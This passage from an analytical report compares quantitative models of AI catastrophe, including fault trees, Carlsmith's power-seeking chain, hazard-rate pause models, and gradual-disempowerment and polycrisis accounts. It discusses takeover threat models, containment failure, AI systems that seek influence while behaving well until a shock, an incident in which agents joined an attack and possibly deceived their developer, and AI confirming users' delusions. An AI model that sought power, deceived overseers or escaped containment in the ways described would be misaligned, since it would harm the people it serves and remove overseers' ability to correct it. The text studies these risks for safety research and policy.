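OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had made it public, so it could only prevent further attacks. A weekly inspection would have had only about a 29 percent chance of falling within an attack that lasted two days. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. A lack of evidence therefore does not seem to have caused the slow discovery, although messages are easier to interpret once investigators know what happened.

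In the espionage campaign among the ten incidents, by contrast, Anthropic detected the hackers' use of its model and disrupted the campaign. Two cases are far too few to establish a typical delay. Public cases are also a biased sample, since companies can't report attacks they never notice and may not disclose the ones they stop early.

SB 53 might not have required a report on the Hugging Face breach. If a breach injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, only the law's fourth category could apply, and that would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and what the test was designed to provoke. If the law did apply, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the breach on 20 July to report it. That deadline, 4 August, was more than three weeks after the attack began. DORA, by contrast, requires a financial firm to measure an incident's duration from the moment it occurred,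 if the firm can establish that, so the time before anyone noticed counts towards the 24-hour threshold.

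## How quantitative models of AI catastrophe treat time

A regulator would need a model that includes durations in order to set a reporting deadline short enough to stop a developing AI failure. Many published models of AI catastrophe leave out durations because they use fault trees and chains of probabilities. Models based on hazard rates are more recent.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

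Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one scenario. Developers build a "seed AI" that can design better versions of itself. These improvements, called a takeoff, lead to an AI far more intelligent than people in all respects, which takes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

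- a takeoff can produce superintelligence
- somebody builds a seed AI
- containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to these conditions, because they thought that many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

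The tree represents time only as a choice between a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, and a soft takeoff, which is slow enough. Both branches belong to the containment condition, but the speed of the takeoff also affects whether the AI's goals are safe. One proposed method, in which trainers reward and punish the AI as it grows, works only in a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff could therefore cause both containment and training to fail, and anyone adding probabilities to the tree would have to account for this common cause.

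The date of the first seed AI also affects the risk in two opposite ways. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that an early seed AI would run on weaker hardware, so it would improve more slowly and be easier to contain. But an early date gives researchers less time to work out how to make its goals safe. The tree can't show which effect is larger, because none of its events has a date.

Some of the tree's logic is also unclear. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the measures for containing a finished superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they say both must fail. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of failing, the first version would give a 75 percent chance that containment fails and the second 25 percent. Elsewhere they label two gates "AND/OR?" because researchers don't know whether one safety measure would be enough or whether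 several must work together.

Barrett and Baum's tree includes no gradual harm. They assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so the harm begins only when the AI uses its power destructively. They also assume that people couldn't make its goals safe after the takeoff. The system can therefore pass through intermediate conditions, but it can't return from the later ones.

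### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each step in a similar chain, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
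| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. A year later, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, according to a summary of the report, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

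Each probability in this calculation is conditional on the earlier steps, so the product is right if the six numbers are, whether or not the steps are independent. But the model has only one date, 2070, and contains no information about whether the steps would take days or decades.

The fourth step would itself be an enormous disaster, with over $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13.5 percent chance that it happens, including an 8.4 percent chance that it happens without leading to existential catastrophe. The final 5 percent estimate for existential catastrophe excludes this more likely outcome. It also doesn't show the chance of recovery separately, because the 40 percent for the fifth step already includes the chance that people respond to the damage and regain control.

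### Does multiplying steps push the answer down?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent was "much too low". The following year he argued that catastrophe is the default, and that many things must go right to avoid it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires all of several conditions, with Soares's, in which any one of several is enough.

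A model's estimate of risk can depend heavily on whether its questions cover things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or things that must all go right to avoid one. Suppose somebody answers "80 percent" to each of six questions. In the first case, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. In the second, 26 percent is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the risk is 74 percent.

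One criticism of multiplying many probabilities is that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 percent, even when the earlier steps make it almost certain, and that these small underestimates compound. Raising each of Carlsmith's six numbers by 10 percentage points, with the last one capped at 100, increases the result from 5 to 13 percent. But in Soares's version, the same reluctance would raise the estimate of risk, because it would understate the probability of each success needed to avoid catastrophe. The criticism is therefore a reason to check the individual steps, but not to prefer one structure over the other.

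Another objection is that the product covers only one route to an AI takeover. A takeover might happen even if the incentives to build such systems were weak, because somebody might build one anyway. Such routes add to the total risk, so the product for one route is a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues report the same concern about recent AI risk models, which cover only some of the possible scenarios. They note that a lower bound can still help compare safety measures but is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

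In the water-main model, an extra stage only delays the burst, because a main that stays watertight this year can start to seep next year. In a product of probabilities, an extra step with a probability below 100 percent lowers the risk permanently, because each step has only one chance to happen. Giving each step one chance is reasonable for a question with a deadline, but a low probability by 2070 can then mean either that the danger has passed or that it has only been delayed.

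In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects that the six steps direct attention to avoiding a catastrophe, when the real aim is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A world that survives until 2070 without reaching such a state is still at risk in 2071.

### Competing outcomes

A model can represent that safe state as a competing outcome, meaning one that ends the process before the catastrophe can happen. Suppose that an AI catastrophe has a constant hazard rate *a* and that researchers find a permanent way to make AI safe at a constant rate *b*. The probability that the catastrophe has come first by time t is

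P(t) = [a/(a + b)] × [1 − exp(−(a + b)t)].

The second factor is the chance that either outcome has happened by time t, and the first is the catastrophe's share of it. If a is 1 percent a year and nobody ever finds a solution, the risk over 50 years is 39 percent, and it approaches 100 percent in the long run. If b is 2 percent a year, the 50-year risk falls to 26 percent and never exceeds 33. (These rates are invented.)

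The formula is the same if the competing outcome is a nuclear war that ends AI development. The risk of an AI catastrophe again falls from 39 to 26 percent, but the chance of one disaster or the other is 78 percent. The drop in AI risk is therefore an improvement only if the competing outcome is a good one.

An entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI risk turned Carlsmith's steps into a race of this kind. Its author gave each move between steps a duration as well as a probability and simulated the race thousands of times. The competing outcomes were an AI catastrophe outside human control, other catastrophes, and a complete solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The probabilities and dates came mostly from the author's 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk.

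Multiplying the survey's average probabilities gave a 9.8 percent risk of an uncontrolled AI catastrophe. Simulating whether the catastrophe or the solution came first gave 6.7 percent, about a third less. The median dates were between 2054 and 2057 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, so a model that used only these medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But the simulation drew its dates from the individual answers, about 20 percent of which put the solution first, so the solution came first in some runs.

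Adding a competing event can only lower the chance that an AI catastrophe comes first, so the direction of this result was certain in advance. The size of the fall is less certain. Much of the lost probability went to other disasters. Some respondents may also have already allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the chance of catastrophe, in which case the race includes the effect of a solution twice.

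The author lists further weaknesses. Some survey questions were ambiguous. The model treats alignment as a single breakthrough that removes all the danger, although progress might come in parts. It makes the breakthrough depend on time, although money or expertise may matter more, and it leaves out how governments would respond. The author therefore advises caution about the numbers and offers them mainly to show that a model's structure can matter as much as its inputs, a modest claim that the simulation supports well.

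The race model can also show how the risk changes if AI arrives later, which Carlsmith's product of probabilities can't. Moving AI's invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the estimated risk, because there was more time for the solution to arrive first. But the model still counts no harm before one of the two arrives, and it assumes that progress towards either never reverses.

### Scenarios with simulated probabilities

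More recent work adapts methods from nuclear safety and computer security. Jackson and colleagues describe several such projects.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and co-authors, adapts a nuclear industry method that combines fault trees and event trees. An assessor examines an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can act on and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces causal paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system, and produces a report card with a range of risk for each category. The paths show the order in which things could happen, but a range of risk contains less information about timing than a survival curve does.

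The non-profit SaferAI has developed numerical models of AI misuse. Malcolm Murray and co-authors set out the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and Steve Barrett and co-authors applied it to cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They take the baseline without AI from historical data. Experts, or language models standing in for them, then judge how much an AI system with a given score on a hacking test would raise each number. Because these estimates are uncertain, the researchers represent the probabilities as distributions and sample from them many times to produce a range for the expected damage per year.

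In a simplified example, attackers make 400 attempts a year, each attempt requires five steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, and a successful attack costs $1 million. About 7.8 percent of attempts succeed (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078), so the expected damage is about $31 million a year.

Unlike Carlsmith's chain, this calculation allows harm to build up, because it adds together the damage from many attacks. It also includes time in a simple way, as a rate per year. But the rate stays constant within the year, and one successful attack doesn't make the next easier or harder. Modeling a cascade of attacks would require adding that dependence.

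The calculation is also sensitive to another kind of dependence. Suppose experts can't tell whether an AI model gives attackers a 40 or an 80 percent chance at each step, and consider the two equally likely. If the simulation draws each step separately, the average success rate is still 7.8 percent. But a model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If all five chances are either 40 or 80 percent together, the average rate is

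(0.4⁵ + 0.8⁵)/2 = 0.169,

and the expected damage rises from $31 million to $68 million. Nobody's estimate for any single step has changed.

Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume that their parameters are independent, though this is rarely justified. They give the example of a model that helps write malware and is therefore likely to help conceal it too. Correcting the assumption takes a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be related and ten parameters have 45. An analyst who has to guess all these relationships may add more uncertainty than the correction removes.

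### Networks without loops

A Bayesian network can represent some of these relationships directly. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Krystal Jackson and several co-authors proposed such a network to estimate whether a cyber threat has crossed a level at which a government or company should act, for example by pausing a model's release. The network includes defences as well as AI capabilities, so evidence about either can change the estimate.

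However, the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop. Suppose strong defences cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 10 percent. Suppose also that a successful attack leads to strong defences 90 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent after a failed one. If both arrows applied at once, multiplying the tables would give these results:

| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
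|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Attack fails | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

These four cases cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.76. The two tables describe different moments, since the defences that affected the attack existed before it and those it prompted came afterwards.

Giving each variable a date prevents loops in the network. January's defences affect February's attack, which affects March's defences, and no arrow points back in time. Dating the variables also makes the network larger. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of eight probabilities, or sixteen if it also depends on its own value in the previous month. If the relationships between variables change over time, each month needs its own tables.

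At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, one of the main concerns was that current models are static. Most models describe a likely attack against a fixed set of defences. In practice, attackers and defenders adapt to each other during an attack, which may last for weeks, and from month to month. Jackson and colleagues doubt that one typical attack can represent a whole year, let alone several. They think it is feasible to add dates, feedback and defenders' responses, but doing so would require many more parameters and increase uncertainty.

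They mention two alternatives, either simulating individual attackers and defenders as they react to each other or keeping the static model and updating it often, preferably whenever important evidence arrives and not only on fixed dates. The workshop's participants feared that the field has too few resources to keep up.

Updating a risk estimate frequently is similar to NIST's method of giving each month its own constant hazard rate. Frequent updates can keep an estimate of present risk accurate, but they don't forecast how that risk will change. Jackson and colleagues point out that adding detail doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because a complicated model with poor data can seem more precise than it is. A plausible compromise is to include time in a model only where a decision depends on it, such as how long defenders take to respond.

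### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard rate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* changes as AI develops. Gan, an economist, models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. An index F measures capability, from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. The hazard rate per month is

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S).

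The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. The second is the step hazard, the danger of developing a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It equals k(F), the danger per unit of progress, multiplied by the speed of progress. S measures what safety research has learned, and this knowledge reduces both dangers by the same proportion. Gan takes the distinction between state and step from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

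The two respond differently to a slowdown. Without safety knowledge, the total hazard over the whole period is

H = ∫₀¹ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF,

where t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability. Slower progress makes t′(F) larger and so increases the first part. The second part stays the same, because the developer still has to take every step. Slowing down therefore lowers the risk only if something useful happens in the extra time.

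Gan's 18-month scenario, with its 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, has a total hazard of 1.386. Suppose the developer stops at the beginning and uses its capability research computers for safety research for a year, then continues at its original pace. The extra knowledge reduces all later hazard to about 10.7 percent of its former level:

- hazard after the pause: 1.386 × 0.107 ≈ 0.149
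- hazard during the pause: 0.011
- probability of catastrophe: 1 − exp(−0.160) ≈ 15%

The size of this fall, from 75 to 15 percent, depends on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan set that productivity so that a different one-year pause, with ordinary safety research, would lower the risk to 40 percent, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The model therefore isn't evidence that a pause would work this well, though it can show how the benefit changes with the timing of the pause and with other assumptions.

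The proportional effect depends less on the starting risk. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though for different questions. If all the hazards were lower, so that development at full speed had a 10 percent risk, the same pause would reduce that risk to about 1.2 percent.

### When a pause helps

A short pause reduces the risk if

m × A > w.

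Here m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of continuing to use the current model. Pausing early works well because most of the hazard is still ahead and the current model is fairly safe. Late in development, the current model is dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. In the example, a pause devoted to safety research stops being worthwhile after month 16.7 of 18. If all the computers serve customers during the pause instead, it stops being worthwhile after month 14.8, because safety knowledge grows more slowly.

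The best time to start a year-long pause can move later if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and old knowledge less useful. Gan tests a case in which research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of all knowledge fades as capability rises. The best pause then begins in month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the beginning. Either change alone makes almost no difference.

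If safety research achieves nothing, a lasting slowdown increases the risk. Cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of the available computing power lengthens development from 18 to 30 months and adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk. A year's pause at the beginning still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the supply of computers keeps growing during the pause and the developer later spends fewer months at each of the most dangerous levels. This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the faster progress after the pause could increase the risk.

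Gan also asks whether a regulator could keep the hazard rate below 0.0492 a month without delaying any level of capability by more than a year. Without safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all computers were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the total would be about 17 of the 30 months that the deadline allows. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, but if it is less than 57 percent of what Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

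Competition makes a slowdown harder to achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies nearly the same hazard model to three companies racing for a commercial prize. Each company gains from finishing first but counts only part of the danger it creates. They finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. A common rule chosen to serve their joint interests would extend development to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1 percent. These figures depend on the same optimistic account of safety research. If state hazard were the only danger and stayed the same at every level of capability, slowing down would add risk even though researchers were learning, because the danger would last longer.

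In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a pause agreed between two countries also lasts only a limited time, because computing power keeps growing and a country that secretly resumes development catches up faster the later it starts. The weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, which leaves less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth the cost of monitoring until month 18.9. Halving that cost extends this to month 31.8.

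### One instant of failure

These models represent time explicitly, with a hazard rate that depends on changing conditions. But they treat the catastrophe as a single event and leave out any harm before it and any recovery afterwards.

Safeguards also hold up better in the main model than they did at Alaska Airlines. Safety knowledge declines only if Gan adds the assumption that it fades as capability rises. During a pause, the hazard rate cannot rise, because the AI stays the same while researchers learn. The model has no variable for harm that could build up while people use the same AI, such as growing dependence on it or smaller disruptions that weaken society.

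By a rough calculation, if lasting damage during the year's pause doubled all later hazard, the risk in the worked example would be 27 percent instead of 15. The damage would have to multiply that hazard by about nine to cancel the benefit of pausing. An early pause could therefore still reduce risk despite a fair amount of accumulated harm, provided that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. Much less damage would cancel the benefit of a late pause, because that benefit is small to begin with.

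Adding stages would also let the model represent recovery separately. Suppose the hazard rate in the example were for losses of control, and people recovered from half of them and then continued development as before. The hazard rate for an irreversible loss would be half as high, and the 75 percent risk would become 50 percent. Because Gan counts only irreversible losses, the hazard rate already accounts for any chance of recovering from a lesser failure. The model has no separate number for that chance, so a government could not use it to find out whether better emergency powers would make recovery more likely.

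## Catastrophe through the accumulation of smaller AI harms

Some philosophers and AI researchers think the accumulated harm that Gan's models leave out could itself lead to existential catastrophe, even if no AI system tries to seize control. Existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which is a higher threshold than several million deaths.

### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

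*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. The usual illustration is an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, and takes all the world's resources to achieve it. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord as an explicit supporter of this view. Ord reserves "catastrophe" for a "single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total.

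Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover. AI systems first cause local problems, for example in labour markets or elections. These problems spread through economic, political and military connections and make each other worse. For instance, increased government surveillance may provoke resistance, which leads to more surveillance and weaker democratic institutions. Society gradually loses its ability to correct such problems, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

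This is a shock model with a falling threshold. Suppose severe shocks arrive at a rate ν of one every ten years, their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and society collapses if a shock is larger than its resilience R. The chance that a given shock causes a collapse is then exp(−R), and the probability of a collapse by time t is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ ν × exp(−R(x)) dx).

If R stays at 7, the risk over 30 years is 0.27 percent. If accumulated harm lowers R by 0.1 a year, from 7 to 4, the risk is 1.7 percent, about six times as high, although shocks are no larger or more frequent. About half of that risk comes in the last six and a half years. (These numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh offers no equations.)

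Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

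The scenario shows how smaller harms could combine into a catastrophe, but not how likely that is. The attack that triggers the collapse causes a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the earlier harms. A simulation could estimate their contribution by applying the same attack to societies with different levels of resilience. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations of the hypothesis but leaves open how to set the critical thresholds.

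### Accounts with and without a final event

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two slow paths to disaster in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving goals that people can measure, which are not quite the goals they care about. An AI system might reduce reported crime, for example, without making anyone safer. As such systems run more of society, people gradually lose the ability to steer it, without any single event marking the loss.

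Christiano's second path ends abruptly. Training produces some AI systems that seek influence, and they behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Then a war, a natural disaster or some other shock makes a few systems fail. Their failures disrupt other systems, until so many automated systems have failed that people can't regain control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence gradually, without a shock or an AI that seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they depend on human participation. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. A state that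 taxes AI profits instead of wages also has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like states that depend on oil revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may remain prosperous but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The second outcome could lead to extinction without any attack on humanity.

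The economy, the state and culture would not necessarily keep each other in check. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it solves an economic problem but makes them more dependent on a state that is itself under pressure to replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

The third account borrows the word "polycrisis", a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, builds the argument from three claims:

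- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and greater inequality.
- These harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mainly on the second claim, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Inequality can destabilise politics, and repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 exhausted health services in the UK. Rich people can buy protection from many harms, which gives them less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

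Bales sees three possible outcomes: extreme concentration of power, loss of control to many competing AI systems, and a takeover by AI. Only the takeover requires anyone to seize power. He argues that each step is plausible enough to investigate, but doesn't claim that the whole sequence is probable.

| Account | What builds up | Sudden event at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative hypothesis | Damage to society's resilience | Yes, a trigger followed by collapse |
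| Christiano's first path | A gap between measured goals and real ones | No |
| Christiano's second path | AI systems that seek influence | Yes, a chain of failures |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of human influence | None needed |
| Polycrisis | Harms that make each other worse | Only if it ends in a takeover |

These accounts are easy to merge. Chin defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with an economy in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live. The "event" in that example is the displacement itself, which could take decades. A warning system designed to detect a trigger might never raise an alarm in this case.

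### Equations for delegation

Several papers from 2026 express parts of these ideas in equations. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a person's capability, H, and the share of tasks they delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. People learn by doing tasks themselves and forget when they delegate. They delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and social pressure strengthens this tendency. Leaving out social pressure, equations with these features are

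dH/dt = αH(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γD(1 − D)(K − H).

Here α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting, and γ how strongly people respond to the difference in capability.

If K is below 1, this system has two stable outcomes, in which people either are fully capable and delegate nothing or have no skill and delegate everything. If K is 0.8 and the other three constants are 1, for example, a person who starts with a capability of 0.7 and initially delegates 10 percent of tasks ends up fully capable, while an equally capable person who initially delegates half of them loses the skill entirely. If K is above 1, anyone who delegates at all eventually delegates everything.

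*The enrichment paradox* concludes that the loss becomes irreversible as H approaches zero, because no skill remains from which to relearn. The paper's own analysis supports this only if H is exactly zero, since capability grows again from any positive amount when delegation is close to zero. Recovery is slow, though. In the equations above, a person who stops delegating takes about three times as long to reach a capability of 0.9 from 0.01 as from 0.5. A permanent loss would need a further cause, such as the death of everyone who could teach the skill.

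*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also finds two outcomes separated by a boundary, and shows that delegation can improve performance in the short term but reduce it in the long term. It considers adjusting reliance on AI more cautiously as a remedy.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies a similar model to institutions. Its main variable is an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend. Delegation to AI systems and disuse both erode this capacity. Public outrage and falling capacity both lead to more delegation. Below a certain level, institutions slide towards complete delegation, and efforts to rebuild human judgement have to compete for funding with AI systems that perform better.

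The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all of them assume that delegation and loss of ability reinforce each other, and this kind of feedback often produces two stable outcomes. The models also have no random shocks, so they resemble gradual disempowerment more than Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which needs a trigger.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) assigns each AI action a small probability of contributing to an irreversible loss, and argues that even rare failures add up as actions become more numerous and more closely connected. If each action independently had a one in a billion chance of causing such a loss, ten million actions would carry a 1 percent risk and a billion would carry a 63 percent risk. This calculation treats the loss as a single event whose rate grows with AI use. It does not model accumulating damage, because earlier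 actions do not make later ones more dangerous.

A model of disempowerment also has to distinguish how much influence people have now from whether they can ever regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separately measures human influence at a given time, from 0 to 1, and the probability that people keep or restore meaningful influence, given that a dangerous process is under way. A low value of either doesn't show that people have already lost influence permanently. Showing that would require explaining why they had no realistic way to regain it.

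Gradual disempowerment has no settled definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines the term clearly, even for military systems alone. It suggests that researchers might then detect the process early by tracking the same measures over time.

### What 1.5 million conversations can measure

The largest relevant measurement is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study that Gomez and colleagues cite. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

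The researchers consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Conversations rarely reveal what someone values, so the study mainly measured the potential for such effects. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirms a user's delusion. The researchers also looked for signs that an effect had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

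| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs of actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions against the user's values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% |

The researchers also looked for actual effects in conversations with only moderate potential, so the second figure is not a subset of the first. If there were 100 million conversations a day, the first figure would mean that about 76,000 of them had severe potential to distort beliefs. The figures for actual effects are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

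Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. It was below 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

The study used one Claude model to remove conversations that seemed irrelevant and another to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation set, more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would pass whenever the human had not chosen "severe".

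In a different set of conversations, which users had submitted with feedback, moderate or severe potential also seems to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different kinds of users may have started to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

These results are hard to convert into numbers for the equations above. Under the study's definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values, whereas skill is one of the two main variables in *The enrichment paradox*. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a person over time to measure whether repeated distortions compound, as Sharma and colleagues suggest they do. A programmer who delegates all their work to Claude might also score zero for disempowerment while contributing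 to the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

To track that process, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much popular culture it produces. A long series of such figures would at least show the direction and speed of change. Estimating a threshold would be much harder, because no society has yet crossed one.

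### Warning and resistance

Slow harms give people time to notice and respond. In the water-main example, repairs reduced the risk of a burst within 30 years from 58 to 13 percent. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse and treat people largely as onlookers. He expects people to resist, citing the textile workers who broke machines in England in 1811 and 1812 and recent union action over AI in the creative industries. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

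Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution, though they think AI-powered surveillance and policing could suppress it. Jedlička also acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. But he is right that neither account explains how strong the resistance would have to be to stop the decline. His alternative is not necessarily safer, because he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

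Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing a problem is not enough, because a company or country that slows down may lose to its rivals. The early signs can also be misleading. In a simplified model they show, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so anyone who used wages as a warning would initially see good news.

Customer feedback may also favour harmful AI behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential positively more often than conversations in general. A company that trained its models to maximise such ratings could make the problem worse.

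In Bales's account, the damage to a society reduces its capacity to make repairs, whereas a leaking water main doesn't harm the repair crew. Whether correction succeeds therefore depends on how early it begins, since the same effort achieves less later. None of these authors has measured how quickly that capacity declines.

### Counting harms and catastrophes twice

Another objection is that accumulated harm may only make society more vulnerable to a decisive event. Bales accepts this for one of his endings. He says that a polycrisis provides no independent argument for expecting an AI takeover, but makes a takeover more likely to succeed by weakening the institutions that might prevent it.

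The shock model shows how this can lead to double counting. Every collapse in it begins with a shock, so an analyst of decisive events would report the whole 1.7 percent risk. An analyst of accumulated harm would report about 1.5 percentage points, the part that would disappear if resilience stayed at 7. Both figures are correct, but adding them gives 3.2 percent, nearly twice the true risk. The overlap is still useful to know because people could avoid those collapses either by preventing shocks or by preserving resilience. Gradual disempowerment without a final event does add to the total, as long as the analyst counts only cases in which no takeover comes first.

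It is also unclear which harms belong in the model, because almost anything bad could be called a stage on the way to catastrophe. Bales notes that one could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's disinformation as two separate harms. He answers that harms should be divided in a natural and useful way, but this leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement.

A stricter test is whether a harm makes a later catastrophe more likely. The WannaCry cyberattack, which Bales mentions, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, but it was a stage towards catastrophe only if it left the health service or the country less able to withstand later shocks. If it led hospitals to improve their defences, it may have reduced the risk. Applying this test requires evidence about what happens after such harms, which a list of incidents can't provide.

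### The case for a decisive event

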